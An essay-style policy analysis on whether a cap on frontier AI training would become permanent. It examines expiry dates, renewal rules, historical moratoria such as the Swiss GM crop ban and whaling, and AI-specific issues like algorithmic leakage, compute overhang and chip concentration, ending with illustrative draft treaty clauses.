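In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president must normally all agree to change a law. Suppose the House and the president want to lift a cap on AI and the Senate wants to keep it. The Senate can keep the cap by doing nothing if the law has no end date, but if the law expires this year, the Senate has to persuade both the House and the president to renew it.

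The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that temporary laws suit new and poorly understood risks because lawmakers can act early and have to come back to the subject when they know more.

An expiry date, though, changes which mistakes are likely and doesn't by itself make mistakes rarer. The table shows how often a cap survives if three bodies decide independently. In the last column, the law lets any two of them renew it.

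| Chance that each body favours the cap | No expiry date | Expiry, all three must renew | Expiry, any two can renew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 1% | 10% |
| 50% | 88% | 13% | 50% |
| 80% | 99% | 51% | 90% |
| 95% | Over 99% | 86% | 99% |

Suppose each of the three bodies has an 80 percent chance of favouring a cap that people still need and a 20 percent chance of favouring one they don't. Without an expiry date, an unnecessary cap survives 49 percent of the time and a necessary one almost never ends. If all three must agree to renew, an unnecessary cap almost never survives, but a necessary one lapses 49 percent of the time. If any two could renew it, each error would happen about 10 percent of the time. The US Constitution doesn't allow Congress to pass laws that way, but a treaty could give the decision to any two of three groups of countries.

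Real legislatures also bargain, which can cancel the effect of an expiry date. Supporters of the embryo riders, for example, can get them renewed by persuading the other bodies that removing them isn't worth a government shutdown, even if those bodies think the riders are a bad idea.

### Why people keep restrictions they might be glad to lose

Sometimes a majority would benefit from ending a restriction but votes to keep it because nobody knows who the winners will be. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows that this can happen even if everyone is rational and willing to take fair bets. In its example, put into dollars, a reform would give $200 to each of 60 voters and take $200 from each of the other 40, for a net gain of $4,000.

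But only 40 of the winners know in advance that they will win. The other 60 voters know that 20 of them will gain and 40 will lose, but not which group they are in. Each of them expects to lose about $67, so the reform fails by 60 votes to 40.

The same uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a bad reform. In another of their examples, a reform passes even though 30 people gain and 70 lose, because most of the future losers expected a small gain. Once the losers find out, they can repeal it. But voters who reject a good reform never find out what they missed, so over time this uncertainty favours keeping things as they are. In South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey, businesses resisted opening the economy to trade and later became its firmest defenders.

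*Resistance to Reform* (2004), a published comment with the same title, disputes that voters would easily correct a bad reform. It argues that once a reform is in force, people move into the activities that benefit from it and then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it with full information at the start. If that is right, a government that lifts an AI cap too early may struggle to bring it back, because companies and their customers will by then depend on the stronger systems.

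People adapt to restrictions as well. Coate and Morris (1995), in *Policy Persistence*, base their theory on the idea that a policy's beneficiaries do things that make it more valuable to them. A company that would lose $1 million if a cap on AI ended tomorrow might spend five years building products around capped systems, after which it would lose $10 million. It would then have ten times as much reason to lobby for the cap, even if the danger from AI had fallen. In the published version, Coate and Morris (1999) argue that voters who foresee this may reject a temporarily useful policy because they expect it to stay. Many people object to a cap on AI for a similar reason.

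A believable end date weakens this effect. If the company is sure the cap will end in five years, it has less reason to build a business that depends on the cap. An end date doesn't help if the legislature always extends it.

The best evidence on persistence suggests a simpler cause, which is that people stop paying attention after the vote. *Persistence in policy* (Cowen, 2023) publicised a paper by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, who studied more than 800 policies that American states had put to close referendums since 1900. Policies that narrowly passed were over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force decades later than policies that narrowly failed. Freitas-Groff's summary of the work, *How long do policy changes matter*, reports no sign that people changed their minds once a policy was in place, or that policies created their own support.

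If policies persist mainly because of inattention, expiry dates should help a great deal, because they force people to revisit those policies. But an AI cap would affect some of the world's richest companies every day, and they wouldn't forget about it. Theories about organised interests may therefore explain an AI cap better than they explain the average state referendum.

### Putting it off until next year

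A small calculation shows how officials could keep postponing the end of a cap, like Bostrom's swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Suppose they count this year's effects in full but give anything later half its weight. Lifting the cap would bring them 10 points of work and political risk in the year they do it, and 16 points of benefit from the year after. Lifting it now scores −10 + 8, or −2, while planning to lift it next year scores half of (−10 + 16), or +3. They therefore promise to lift it next year, and when next year comes they face the same numbers.

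An expiry date breaks this cycle only if renewing the cap takes a lot of work. If that work subtracts 1 point, the officials get 3 − 1, or +2, which is better than the −2 from letting the cap lapse, so they will renew it every time. If it subtracts 6 points, they get −3 and let the cap end. By this reasoning, an expiry date is nearly useless if staff can renew the cap by copying a rider from last year's bill, but it might work if renewal requires a separate debate and vote.

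Bostrom also raises the possibility that the people in charge will always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting. This is harder to fix with an expiry date, since each group could renew the cap. Giving elderly and seriously ill people a formal part in the review would at least show decision-makers what they could lose by waiting. A fixed date also removes some of the discretion over timing that Bostrom thinks makes indefinite delay more likely.

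### Switzerland's five years

The Swiss ban on growing genetically modified (GM) crops is the clearest case of a moratorium that outlasted its expiry date. In November 2005, 55.7 percent of voters backed a five-year ban, against the advice of the government and parliament. One purpose was to gather evidence about the risks. The ban covers commercial growing, but field trials and imports of approved GM food remain legal. Parliament has extended it five times, most recently in June 2025, and it now runs to the end of 2030, according to *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, a page by the SECB, the government's advisory committee on biosafety.

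*Das Gentechnikrecht im Wandel* (Isliker, Fischer and Hettich, 2026) traces how the reasons for extending the Swiss ban changed. The first extension, to 2013, was meant to give a national research programme time to finish. In 2012 the programme's leaders concluded that GM crops were no riskier in principle than conventionally bred ones, but parliament extended the ban anyway. The government then cited public scepticism and the value of "GM-free" as a mark of quality for Swiss farming, and later the need to study new gene-editing methods and to see what the European Union would do. In 2025 the reason was that parliament needed time to pass new rules.

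Some of the delay came from a deadline nobody enforced. When parliament extended the ban to 2025, it told the government to submit a draft law by mid-2024 on plants bred with the new methods. The government postponed this to mid-2025 and then to early 2026, according to *Verlängerung des bestehenden Gentechnik-Moratoriums* (2024), a report by the lower house's science committee, the Kommission für Wissenschaft, Bildung und Kultur des Nationalrates. The committee proposed extending the ban by two years, but the government asked for five, and the lower house agreed by 153 votes to 42, bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* reports.

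The draft law was still in preparation in June 2026, according to naturalsciences.ch's *Regulation of New Genomic Techniques*. It would lift the ban for plants without genes from other species, but the first plant of each kind would still need a full risk assessment. Isliker and colleagues doubt that this would open the market much. Older kinds of GM crop would stay banned until 2030 in any case.

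Swissinfo reports that fear of a "legal vacuum" was one reason for the latest extension of the Swiss moratorium. The gap would have been smaller than that phrase suggests, because Swiss law already contains a permit system for GM seed, which the moratorium suspends and which would apply again if it expired. Sellers would need a federal permit, with a risk assessment, labelling and a limit of ten years per permit. Drafters can learn from this that a fallback has to be familiar and trusted as well as written into law, or legislators will act as if it didn't exist.

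It is less clear that the ban has outlived its purpose. Gathering evidence was only one of its original aims. Supporters also wanted to keep Swiss farming free of GM crops, and still do. Schuller (2026) reports in *Gentech* that when the European Parliament voted in June to loosen its own rules, Swiss groups that defend GM-free food promised to resist any similar change, while the industry's associations welcomed the vote. The business of selling GM-free food fits Coate and Morris's theory, but demand for that food existed before the ban, so the ban can't have created all of it.

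The loss also seems small so far. The science committee found no visible effect on the Swiss economy, although Isliker and colleagues report that applied research has become less attractive there. The important point for AI is that the ban continued despite having an expiry date and a research programme that produced a clear answer.

### Offshore drilling, where the restriction lapsed

In 1981 Congress barred the Interior Department from spending money on new oil and gas leases off part of California. The ban was a rider on an annual spending law, like the ones on embryo research. Congress renewed it each year for more than 25 years and widened it until it covered most of the Atlantic and Pacific coasts and much of the eastern Gulf of Mexico.

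In the summer of 2008 petrol passed $4 a gallon. President George W. Bush lifted the presidential ban on offshore drilling in July and called on Congress to drop its own. Democratic leaders wanted to keep some limits, but they faced a likely veto and a possible government shutdown weeks before an election. They left the congressional ban out of the spending bill, and it lapsed at the end of September.

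The expiry date mattered here because it let a president and a minority in Congress end a restriction they could not have repealed. The ban had carried an expiry date every year since 1981, but now tens of millions of drivers were feeling higher fuel costs and blaming the ban, though new wells would have taken years to produce any oil.

Ending the ban also didn't lead to drilling, because the Interior Department still had to schedule a lease sale before anyone could drill. In March 2010 President Obama proposed opening part of the Atlantic coast, but the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf three weeks later, and by December the government had dropped the plan. By the end of 2025 it had sold no new leases off the Atlantic coast or California.

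### A review date for whaling

In 1982 members of the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 to set catch limits for commercial whaling at zero, starting with the 1985–86 season. They promised to assess whale stocks by 1990 and consider other limits. But the limits would stay at zero after that date unless three-quarters of the votes cast were for changing them.

The commission's scientists spent years on a cautious formula for calculating how many whales people could catch without endangering a population. In 1993 members declined to adopt it, and the chair of the scientific committee resigned in protest. The members accepted the formula a year later but refused to use it until they had agreed on an inspection system, which they never did. By then many governments opposed whaling on moral grounds, however large the whale populations were.

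A 2018 vote shows how much the default mattered. Japan proposed resuming commercial whaling of plentiful species and lost by 41 to 27, winning 40 percent of the votes when it needed 75 percent. Its opponents had only 60 percent, so the moratorium on commercial whaling would have ended if it had needed 75 percent of the votes to continue.

Defenders of the whaling moratorium correctly point out that several species were still far below their old numbers and that most members wanted it kept. Still, the case shows that a review date has little effect if the old rule continues whatever the review finds. It also shows that countries may opt out of a rule they can't change. Norway, which was exempt because it had lodged a formal objection, resumed whaling in 1993, and Japan left the commission in 2019. A country that could build advanced AI might opt out of an AI cap in the same way.

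### How often sunset reviews end anything

American states have tried expiry dates on a large scale. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about three dozen states had copied it by the early 1980s. Under these laws, an agency typically closes on a set date unless the legislature reviews and renews it. Several states later dropped the system because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few important agencies.

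Texas has one of the most active systems for reviewing agencies. Since 1977, out of several hundred reviews, its legislature has abolished about 40 agencies and merged or transferred about 50 more. More often, a review changes how an agency works. Supporters count this as success, and it probably is, but changing how an agency works is different from ending a restriction.

Occupational licensing is a closer comparison, because it restricts an activity and benefits the people who already hold licences. *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States* (2015), by the economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons, found only eight cases in forty years where a state had stopped licensing an occupation, although many states had reviewed their licensing boards under sunset laws. One was Alabama, which stopped licensing barbers in 1983 and started again thirty years later. Licence holders turn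 up to defend the rules when they are reviewed, while people who might have entered the trade rarely know that a review is taking place.

Expiry dates also give leverage to people who want something unrelated. In 2017 the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, was due to expire, though hardly anybody wanted it to close. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who wanted a law on which public toilets transgender people could use, let the session end without the bill that would have saved the board, so the governor had to call a special session. Two years later the legislature failed to renew the board that licenses plumbers, though hardly anybody wanted that one to close either, and the governor kept it open with emergency powers.

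Legal scholars disagree about whether temporary laws are worth these drawbacks. In *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), Rebecca Kysar argued that expiring tax breaks let legislators collect support from the same lobbyists repeatedly. Congress created a research tax credit in 1981, for example, and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. In *Lasting Legislation* (2011), she argued more broadly against making temporary laws the norm. A company would probably pay less for a two-year benefit than for a permanent one, so frequent renewals don't necessarily increase total lobbying, but they do keep lobbyists involved in the decision.

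Sofia Ranchordás is more hopeful. In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), she argued that expiry dates suit fields where technology moves faster than lawmakers' knowledge, provided the law sets out from the start how officials will evaluate it. Her condition explains some of the failures, since neither embryo rider requires an evaluation before Congress renews it.

### When a restriction lapses too soon

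In July 2023 the federal programme that protected American chemical plants from terrorists expired. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul objected to a quick vote in the Senate, and Congress went into its summer recess. Inspectors lost the power to enter plants that held dangerous chemicals, and the government could no longer check new workers there against its list of suspected terrorists. More than two years later Congress had still not restored it, although nobody had shown that the risk had fallen.

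The expiry mechanism worked as designed here, because the side that wanted the rule had to win every vote. A similar lapse in an AI cap could do far more damage. If a developer trained an uncontrollable system in the weeks before the legislature returned, renewing the cap afterwards would be useless.

The harm can also appear long after a rule lapses. Colorado's legislature let its licensing of funeral directors expire in 1983. In 2023 investigators found nearly 200 decaying bodies in a funeral home whose owners had given some families fake ashes. The state brought licensing back in 2024, though licensing might not have prevented the crime. Because the change had looked harmless for decades, a review in 1990 or 2000 would have found little reason to reverse it.

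Companies can prepare for an expiry date too. Finke notes that AI developers who felt sure a cap would end could use the last part of the term to prepare, which would make the date itself more dangerous. They could buy chips, build data centres and design training runs to start on the first legal day. Wind power shows how strongly firms respond to expiry dates. When a US tax credit was due to expire at the end of 2012, developers rushed to finish about 13 gigawatts of wind farms that year, then built about 1 gigawatt the year after. With an AI cap, the rush would come after the date instead of before it, and every developer would know that its rivals were planning the same thing.

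Finke adds that a known expiry date lets everyone who wants to influence governments concentrate their efforts around it. AI companies would campaign against renewal, and so might countries that had fallen behind and wanted to catch up. Supporters of the cap could campaign too, but they would probably have less money, and losing a single renewal would end the cap.

### Textile quotas and a ban on renewal

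One long-lived restriction ended because governments had forbidden themselves to extend it. In 1961, importing countries agreed to limit cotton textile imports for one year. They then replaced that agreement with a series of longer and broader ones, which kept limits in place for more than four decades. The last one took effect in 1995, set an end date of 1 January 2005, and ruled out any extension. In 2004, textile makers in dozens of countries asked for more time, but the quotas ended on schedule.

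The agreement was also supposed to loosen the quotas in stages. But importing countries could choose which products to free first, and they mostly chose ones they had hardly restricted, so nearly all the real change came on the last day. Chinese exports of some clothes rose several-fold within months, and millions of garments piled up in European ports after the European Union brought back limits. The EU could do this because China, when it joined the World Trade Organization, had accepted a special safeguard against export surges until the end of 2008.

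The case is a useful model for an AI cap, although these quotas protected jobs rather than lives and governments could reverse a mistake within months. A ban on extensions can hold against heavy lobbying. The steps for phasing out a restriction need to be fixed in advance so that nobody can leave the hardest ones until last. A safeguard that outlasts the main restriction makes it easier to lift that restriction.

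### Choosing the terms

The **length of the term** should depend on how long the research takes. Switzerland's research programme ran from 2007 to 2011, but the first moratorium was due to end in November 2010, so parliament had a good reason to extend it before anyone had seen the results. Terms that are too short also make renewal routine. Britain passed an anti-terrorism law in 1974, days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham, and set it to expire after six months. Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until a permanent law took effect in 2001. But a longer term keeps a cap in place unnecessarily if the danger passes early. Five years, the term Finke proposes and the drug user-fee law uses, is a reasonable compromise if research starts on the first day.

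The **majority needed to renew** a cap determines whether it is more likely to last too long or end too soon. Requiring a large majority helps protect people from a cap that has outlived its purpose, but lets a minority end one they still need. A simple majority balances these risks more evenly. Drafters could also raise the requirement with each renewal, since a danger that still justifies a cap after ten years should convince more people than it did at the start. That would be a mistake if the risk grew while public interest faded.

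A **limit on renewals** worked for textiles because governments could have extended the quotas only by negotiating a new agreement. It would be weaker in national law, since one legislature can't stop the next from passing the same cap again. But the next legislature would still have to pass a new law in the ordinary way, instead of changing one date in an old one. In the worst case, the renewals run out while everyone agrees that the danger remains, so the limit needs a fallback.

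An **independent report before the vote** gives legislators findings to respond to, though the Swiss example shows that they can ignore them. A drafter can make that harder by requiring the legislature to vote on renewal separately from any other bill, at least three months after the report, and to state which danger justifies another term. Legislators could still legally change the reason for the cap, but the change would be public. The report should come from people whose jobs don't depend on the cap, unlike the FDA's reviewers, whose jobs depend on drug fees.

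**Stepwise relaxation** limits how far developers can advance on the first day and produces the evidence that Fernandez and Rodrik's voters lacked. If a government raises the limit tenfold and people see who gains and who loses, they can judge the next step better. The method depends on being able to stop or go back, so each step has to be small enough that a mistake would be survivable.

The **fallback safety rule** is what applies if nobody renews the cap. Chemical plants had no such rule, so legislators had to choose between the full programme and nothing. An AI law could require developers to keep getting approval for each training run above the old limit after the cap ends. A lapse would then be less dangerous and easier for a cautious legislator to accept, since voting against renewal would no longer mean voting for no rules.

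Added to the redrafted treaty, these choices might look like this. As before, the numbers are only illustrative.

6. Clauses 1 to 5 end five years after the treaty takes effect. Members may renew them twice, for two years each time.
7. For this vote, the members form three groups: the United States, China and everyone else. Any two groups can renew.
8. A year before each end date, scientists who do not sit on the panel publish a report on the dangers of raising the limit and the costs of keeping it.
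9. When clauses 1 to 5 end, the limit rises tenfold, and then tenfold again each year.
10. Until members replace this clause, nobody may train a system above 10²⁴ operations without an approved safety case, even if the limit in clause 9 would allow it. Each country's own regulator decides within 180 days and publishes its reasons. Any member can ask the panel to suspend an approval for up to 90 days.

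The cap could last nine years at most, just short of what Barnett would call an indefinite pause. No single government could extend or end it by refusing to vote. The United States or China might not accept that the other members could renew the cap against its wishes. Either could still leave the treaty, so a renewal that one of them strongly opposed might not hold.

Clause 9 prevents a sudden jump, and clause 10 keeps some protection if the members fail to renew in time. But national regulators would face pressure to approve their own companies' systems, so other members can ask for a short suspension. Like the redraft, the fallback is weak on systems far more capable than people. If nobody could honestly write a safety case for such a system, a strict regulator would refuse every application, which would in effect continue the cap, while a lenient regulator would approve systems that nobody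 could show to be safe.

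## How a cap on AI would differ from earlier caps

A cap can end because a government lifts it or because developers get round it until it no longer holds anyone back. Few people got round the restrictions on nuclear power and new drugs, because nobody could build a power reactor in secret and a company that ignored the FDA could not legally sell its drug. A cap on AI would be harder to maintain, because training gets cheaper every year and trained systems are easy to copy. That makes a permanent cap less likely than the precedents suggest, but a cap could also fail before stronger systems are safe. Other features of AI, such as the small number of chip makers, would help a cap last.

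### Cheaper training

A fixed limit on training operations would allow more capable AI systems over time. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers need only a third as many operations each year to reach the same ability. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in about four years, and a developer could then train it legally under the limit Scher and colleagues propose.

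Recent evidence suggests that leakage could be fast. Kaplan (2026) argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth of AI abilities. Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer, trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and some of those models advanced the frontier. *My picture of the present in AI* roughly estimates that 60 to 80 percent of AI progress comes from algorithms, and the rest from bigger training runs and more data.

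The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls Kaplan's figure really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Under Plan A, the rival to the MIRI treaty, developers could safely publish better training methods because inspectors would watch every data centre large enough to use them. If frontier systems need less computing power than people assumed, unmonitored data centres may soon be large enough to use those methods. Another user replied that Kaplan's figure covers most of the year's Claude models and that the largest may have used more computing power.

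Better methods don't help every developer equally. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example, with invented numbers, of a method that makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵ operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰. With methods like this, developers working far below the frontier would catch up more slowly than the threefold yearly gain implies.

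To hold AI's ability constant, regulators would have to cut the limit by about two-thirds every year. After five years, the limit would be about 4 × 10²¹ operations, which is less than the draft treaty now lets anyone use without permission. Unlike cannabis, which stayed in Schedule I for as long as officials did nothing, a limit on operations gets weaker unless officials act, so it is unlikely to become permanent through inertia alone.

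### Overhang and the fear of a sudden jump

An overhang is progress that accumulates during a cap but can't be used until the cap ends. Suppose a developer can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations when a limit of 10²⁴ takes effect. If the price of computing power halves every two and a half years, in line with the long-run trend Barnett cited, the same money will buy four times as much after five years. If the cap ended then, the developer could afford a training run 400 times the old limit.

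Better algorithms would add less to this jump, because developers would already be using most of them below the limit. The exceptions are methods like the one in Davidson's example, which help most in very large training runs.

A cap on ability, enforced by testing what systems can do, would leak less but build up a larger overhang. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would be 243 times as efficient after five years. If computing power also became four times cheaper over that time, the same training budget would buy the equivalent of almost 1,000 times as much computing power as when the cap began. Restricting research into training methods, as the MIRI treaty would, reduces both leakage and overhang.

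This jump grows with every extension of a cap, and Barnett expected fear of it to keep governments from lifting the cap. Bostrom adds that people would have had no chance to get used to systems of intermediate strength. In his most extreme case, the pause lasts until people can build superintelligence on consumer hardware, at which point no government could control it.

The same facts are also a reason to lift a cap early. If the jump will be larger next year, an official who fears it should prefer to face it now, unless another year of safety research would reduce the danger by more than the overhang increases it. Barnett's prediction is most plausible when officials decide one year at a time and each hopes to leave the jump to a successor. An overhang therefore makes entrenchment more likely, but much less so if the law already specifies how the cap will end.

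### Raising the limit in steps

Governments can remove a limit in stages. Under clause 9 of the redrafted treaty, the limit would rise from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations on the first day, to 10²⁶ a year later and to 10²⁷ a year after that. The developer in the example could by then afford about 7 × 10²⁶, so the limit would no longer constrain it. This schedule would spread the 400-fold jump over two years, and regulators could study each generation of systems before the next.

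Barnett anticipated part of this reply. He wrote that governments might lift a pause "only very slowly", which he thought would have much the same effect as an indefinite moratorium. Two years is not slow in that sense. Lifting the cap in steps makes each decision less frightening, but if each step needs approval, the process could take far longer than two years, because opponents would have more decisions to block and officials could stop at any step.

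AI companies have begun to discuss steps of their own. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. A company would promise not to cross each limit until it could understand and monitor its systems well enough. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, who thinks loss is a much better measure than computing power alone because so much recent progress comes from efficiency. A limit on loss would still work if pretraining needed less computing power, since it measures the result instead of the computing power used.

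A cap based on pretraining loss would also miss abilities that models gain later. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. This can make a model far more able without changing its pretraining loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, while o3 scored 149.

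Anthropic's objections to a limit on pretraining follow from this. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic argues that companies would rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods, which is the overhang problem again. Anthropic would prefer to measure what finished systems can do, how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI research they do themselves, with outside evaluators checking the results.

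The right size for a step is also uncertain. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A step of 0.1 would have lasted four and a half years at the old pace but less than eight months at the new one. Measured abilities have not sped up as much, and researchers disagree about why. A timetable written in 2025 could therefore have been badly wrong by the end of 2026, which is a reason to let a panel adjust the later steps.

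### Rivalry between states and firms

Barnett compared countries that might break a cap to tax havens. Governments have tried for years to stop countries from attracting money with low taxes, but tax havens survive because they profit from not cooperating. A country that built advanced AI while others kept to the cap could gain far more. Barnett thought it might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

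Rivalry can also weaken a restriction before it starts. In May 2026 President Trump postponed signing an order on vetting AI models because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). He signed a revised order on 2 June, after officials had cut the review period from 90 days to 30 (eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*). A cap lasting years would face much more pressure of this kind than even the original 90-day review.

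Rivalry between companies does less to keep a cap from becoming permanent once a law binds all of them. A company that obeys a national cap loses nothing to domestic competitors that must obey it too, and the leading company may welcome a rule that stops others from overtaking it. Rivalry between states therefore does more to prevent permanence, unless a global agreement binds them too.

### Bostrom's three kinds of pause

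Bostrom uses this reasoning to compare three kinds of pause, which differ in who imposes them. He thinks each kind is more likely to become permanent than the one before, because it leaves fewer rivals free to continue.

1. **A leading company uses up its lead.** It stops to work on safety while it is still ahead. If the danger is clear, the first rival to catch up might agree to wait too, but as more companies reach the same level, one of them will eventually go on. This pause needs no new regulator and carries little risk of permanence. It would also be short, because the leading companies are only months apart.

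2. **A government imposes a moratorium.** No domestic rival can end this one by catching up. A government could instead allow development once systems meet safety standards, though Bostrom doubts that anyone could define the standards precisely enough. It might also exempt military work, which would continue in secret under a cap that looked intact.

3. **Countries agree on a prohibition.** If they enforce it tightly, nothing outside the agreement forces its members to reconsider. If they enforce it loosely, development continues in the least cooperative countries or in secret programmes.

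This ranking is based on incentives, and the precedents mostly fit it. Scientists ended the pauses they had imposed on themselves in 1974 and 2012, while Congress has kept the two embryo riders, and an international commission has kept the moratorium on whaling. But textile quotas were also international, and they ended on the date the participating countries had agreed.

Bostrom also describes a more limited international pause that avoids much of the danger. If American and Chinese developers were equally advanced when dangerous systems came within reach, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that the biggest data centres were idle. The agreement would not need to cover the whole world or last for years.

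### A concentrated chip supply

Any well-equipped university laboratory could have spliced genes in 1974. But training a frontier AI system takes large numbers of advanced chips, and only one or a few companies in the world can do the most advanced work at several stages of chip production. In his article for AI Impacts, Heninger argues that AI is easier to regulate than many technologies because only a few companies have to cooperate.

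Chips also matter for algorithms, since researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

Speed of progress in software ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If a cap cut research computing power to a tenth and left labour unchanged, progress would continue at about 35 percent of its former speed. The table shows the model's results for the leak described earlier, starting from the threefold yearly gain.

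| What the cap does to research | Speed of progress | Years until 10²⁴ operations achieve what 10²⁶ do now |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 4 |
| Cuts computing power to a tenth | 35% | 12 |
| Cuts computing power and labour to a tenth | 10% | 42 |

The exponents are rough, so the exact years mean little. But the table shows why a cap that covers research could last several times as long as one that covers only large training runs. Control of chips makes a cap more likely to become entrenched because it blocks the easiest way to get around it, though it doesn't make officials less willing to lift the cap.

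### Software that anyone can copy

A government that allows one nuclear reactor can still refuse the next, but a trained AI system is a file, and anyone who obtains it can run it on suitable hardware or pass it on. If a developer broke a cap and published the resulting system, or a thief stole it, the cap would fail far beyond the country where that happened. That risk makes a permanent cap on AI less likely.

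It also makes lifting a cap harder to reverse. The FDA can withdraw a dangerous drug, but no regulator could recall a system that thousands of people had downloaded. A cautious official would therefore want more certainty before allowing AI systems above the limit than before approving a medicine. Drafters could reduce this problem by requiring developers to keep newly permitted systems on their own computers at first, so that the systems could still be switched off.

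A cap that stops anyone from building superintelligence would be easier to maintain than one imposed after somebody had built it. Heninger observes that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread. By his count, about ten countries have nuclear weapons, but only the United States and France developed them independently.

### More than a billion existing users

When scientists halted recombinant DNA research in 1974, the public didn't lose any products. More than a billion people now use AI, so a cap set below current systems would meet fierce opposition.

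A cap at the current level would take nothing from these users. They would miss out only on systems that nobody had built yet, and like the patients who died waiting for unapproved drugs, they could not point to what they had lost. The number of users makes a cap less likely to last if it removes existing systems, but more likely to last if it leaves them in place, as most proposals would.

Companies could also do well under such a cap. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing AI by moving computing power from research to other uses, such as serving customers. In their example, the share of computing power a company uses to make its systems more capable falls from 66 to 20 percent, and 51 percent goes to serving customers. By Tadepalli's formula, progress would slow by about 40 percent if the number of researchers stayed the same. Users would get faster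 and cheaper service, and the company would keep earning money.

That makes a slowdown easier to accept and so easier to prolong. As Coate and Morris would predict, companies that had built their business on capped systems might come to prefer the cap. The chips that served customers would also add to the overhang, because a company could switch many of them to training as soon as the cap ended.

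### The size of the benefit and the danger

The benefits of superintelligence could reach almost everyone. Few members of Congress will ever need mitochondrial donation, but all of them and their families will grow old. Past halts tended to end where the people who could lift them also lost something by keeping them. By that measure, legislators should be keen to lift a cap on AI.

But policymakers would first have to believe in the benefits of AI. Heninger points out that they don't know AI will make their country rich, only that somebody is telling them it will. Supporters of other technologies have made similar promises. A cap also delays the evidence that could convince policymakers.

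People disagree just as much about how bad life would be without stronger AI. The writer Scott Alexander estimated a more than 50 percent chance that, without AI, humanity would be dead or "careening towards Venezuela" within a century. Heninger thinks the problems Alexander lists, such as engineered pathogens and economic stagnation, are real but nowhere near that dangerous. He expects people to keep making progress in other fields, including fusion power and space travel. Legislators who agreed with Heninger would feel less urgency to lift a cap.

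Governments would be more cautious about lifting a cap on AI than they were with earlier technologies, because the danger is greater. An official who wrongly approves a drug may cause thousands of deaths before doctors notice, but wrongly lifting a cap on AI might kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake. The bias toward caution that the FDA's critics describe would therefore be stronger here, and partly justified. AI's large benefits would also give everyone outside these governments' control more reason to break the cap. Together, the danger and the benefits make the cap more likely to end through cheating than through a decision that stronger AI had become safe.

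### Would a very long halt need a police state?

Barnett and Heninger disagree about what it would take to stop AI for a very long time. Barnett started from the human brain, which runs on about 12 watts. Using one estimate of the brain's computing power, he calculated that developers should eventually be able to train a human-level system with about 10²⁴ operations, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. The MIRI treaty's ban would begin at the same number, so a developer might one day build such a system within the limit.

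Better algorithms also come largely from small experiments and published ideas. Barnett argued that to stop this work, governments would have to police research that most people regard as free speech, in every country, and perhaps go to war with countries that refused to join. He feared the damage would outlast the halt. East and West Germans still vote differently decades after reunification, and people who had lived under a global police state might take as long to recover.

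Heninger asks readers to imagine telling somebody in 1978 that American companies would not start and finish a new nuclear plant for decades. That person might have guessed that the cause would be a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a world government. In his account, an ordinary agency made reactors too expensive, and the rest of society carried on. Regulation was only one cause of the stagnation, so the example is weaker than he suggests, but it still shows that a major technology can stall for decades in a free country.

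He also doubts that research moves abroad when one country restricts it. Innovation depends on skilled people, investors and reliable laws, which tend to be concentrated in a few places and are hard to reproduce elsewhere. Russia and China approved Covid vaccines before Western countries did, but he thinks those vaccines worked less well because the best medical research remained in the West. American law can also reach people who leave. The cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried moved his business to the Bahamas and was still tried in New York.

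This argument applies less well to AI than to vaccines. China already has strong AI companies, so it would not have to build an industry from nothing if the United States stopped alone. Heninger accepts that AI research is easier to do remotely than most research, and that treaties can fail, as when the Soviet Union signed one against biological weapons and went on making them.

The effect of a halt would depend heavily on whether algorithms kept improving during it. Heninger expects progress to slow dramatically as money and talent move to other industries. If research labour and computing power both fell to a tenth, the leak in the table would take about 42 years, close to the length of the halt he has in mind. But he wrote in 2023, before AI systems did much AI research. METR estimates that AI caused 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research, while Tadepalli puts the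 share below half after allowing for the extra computing power given to researchers. Even on the lower estimate, capped AI systems could replace some of the people who left. Reactors never helped to design better reactors, so a cap on AI would probably leak faster than the nuclear precedent suggests.

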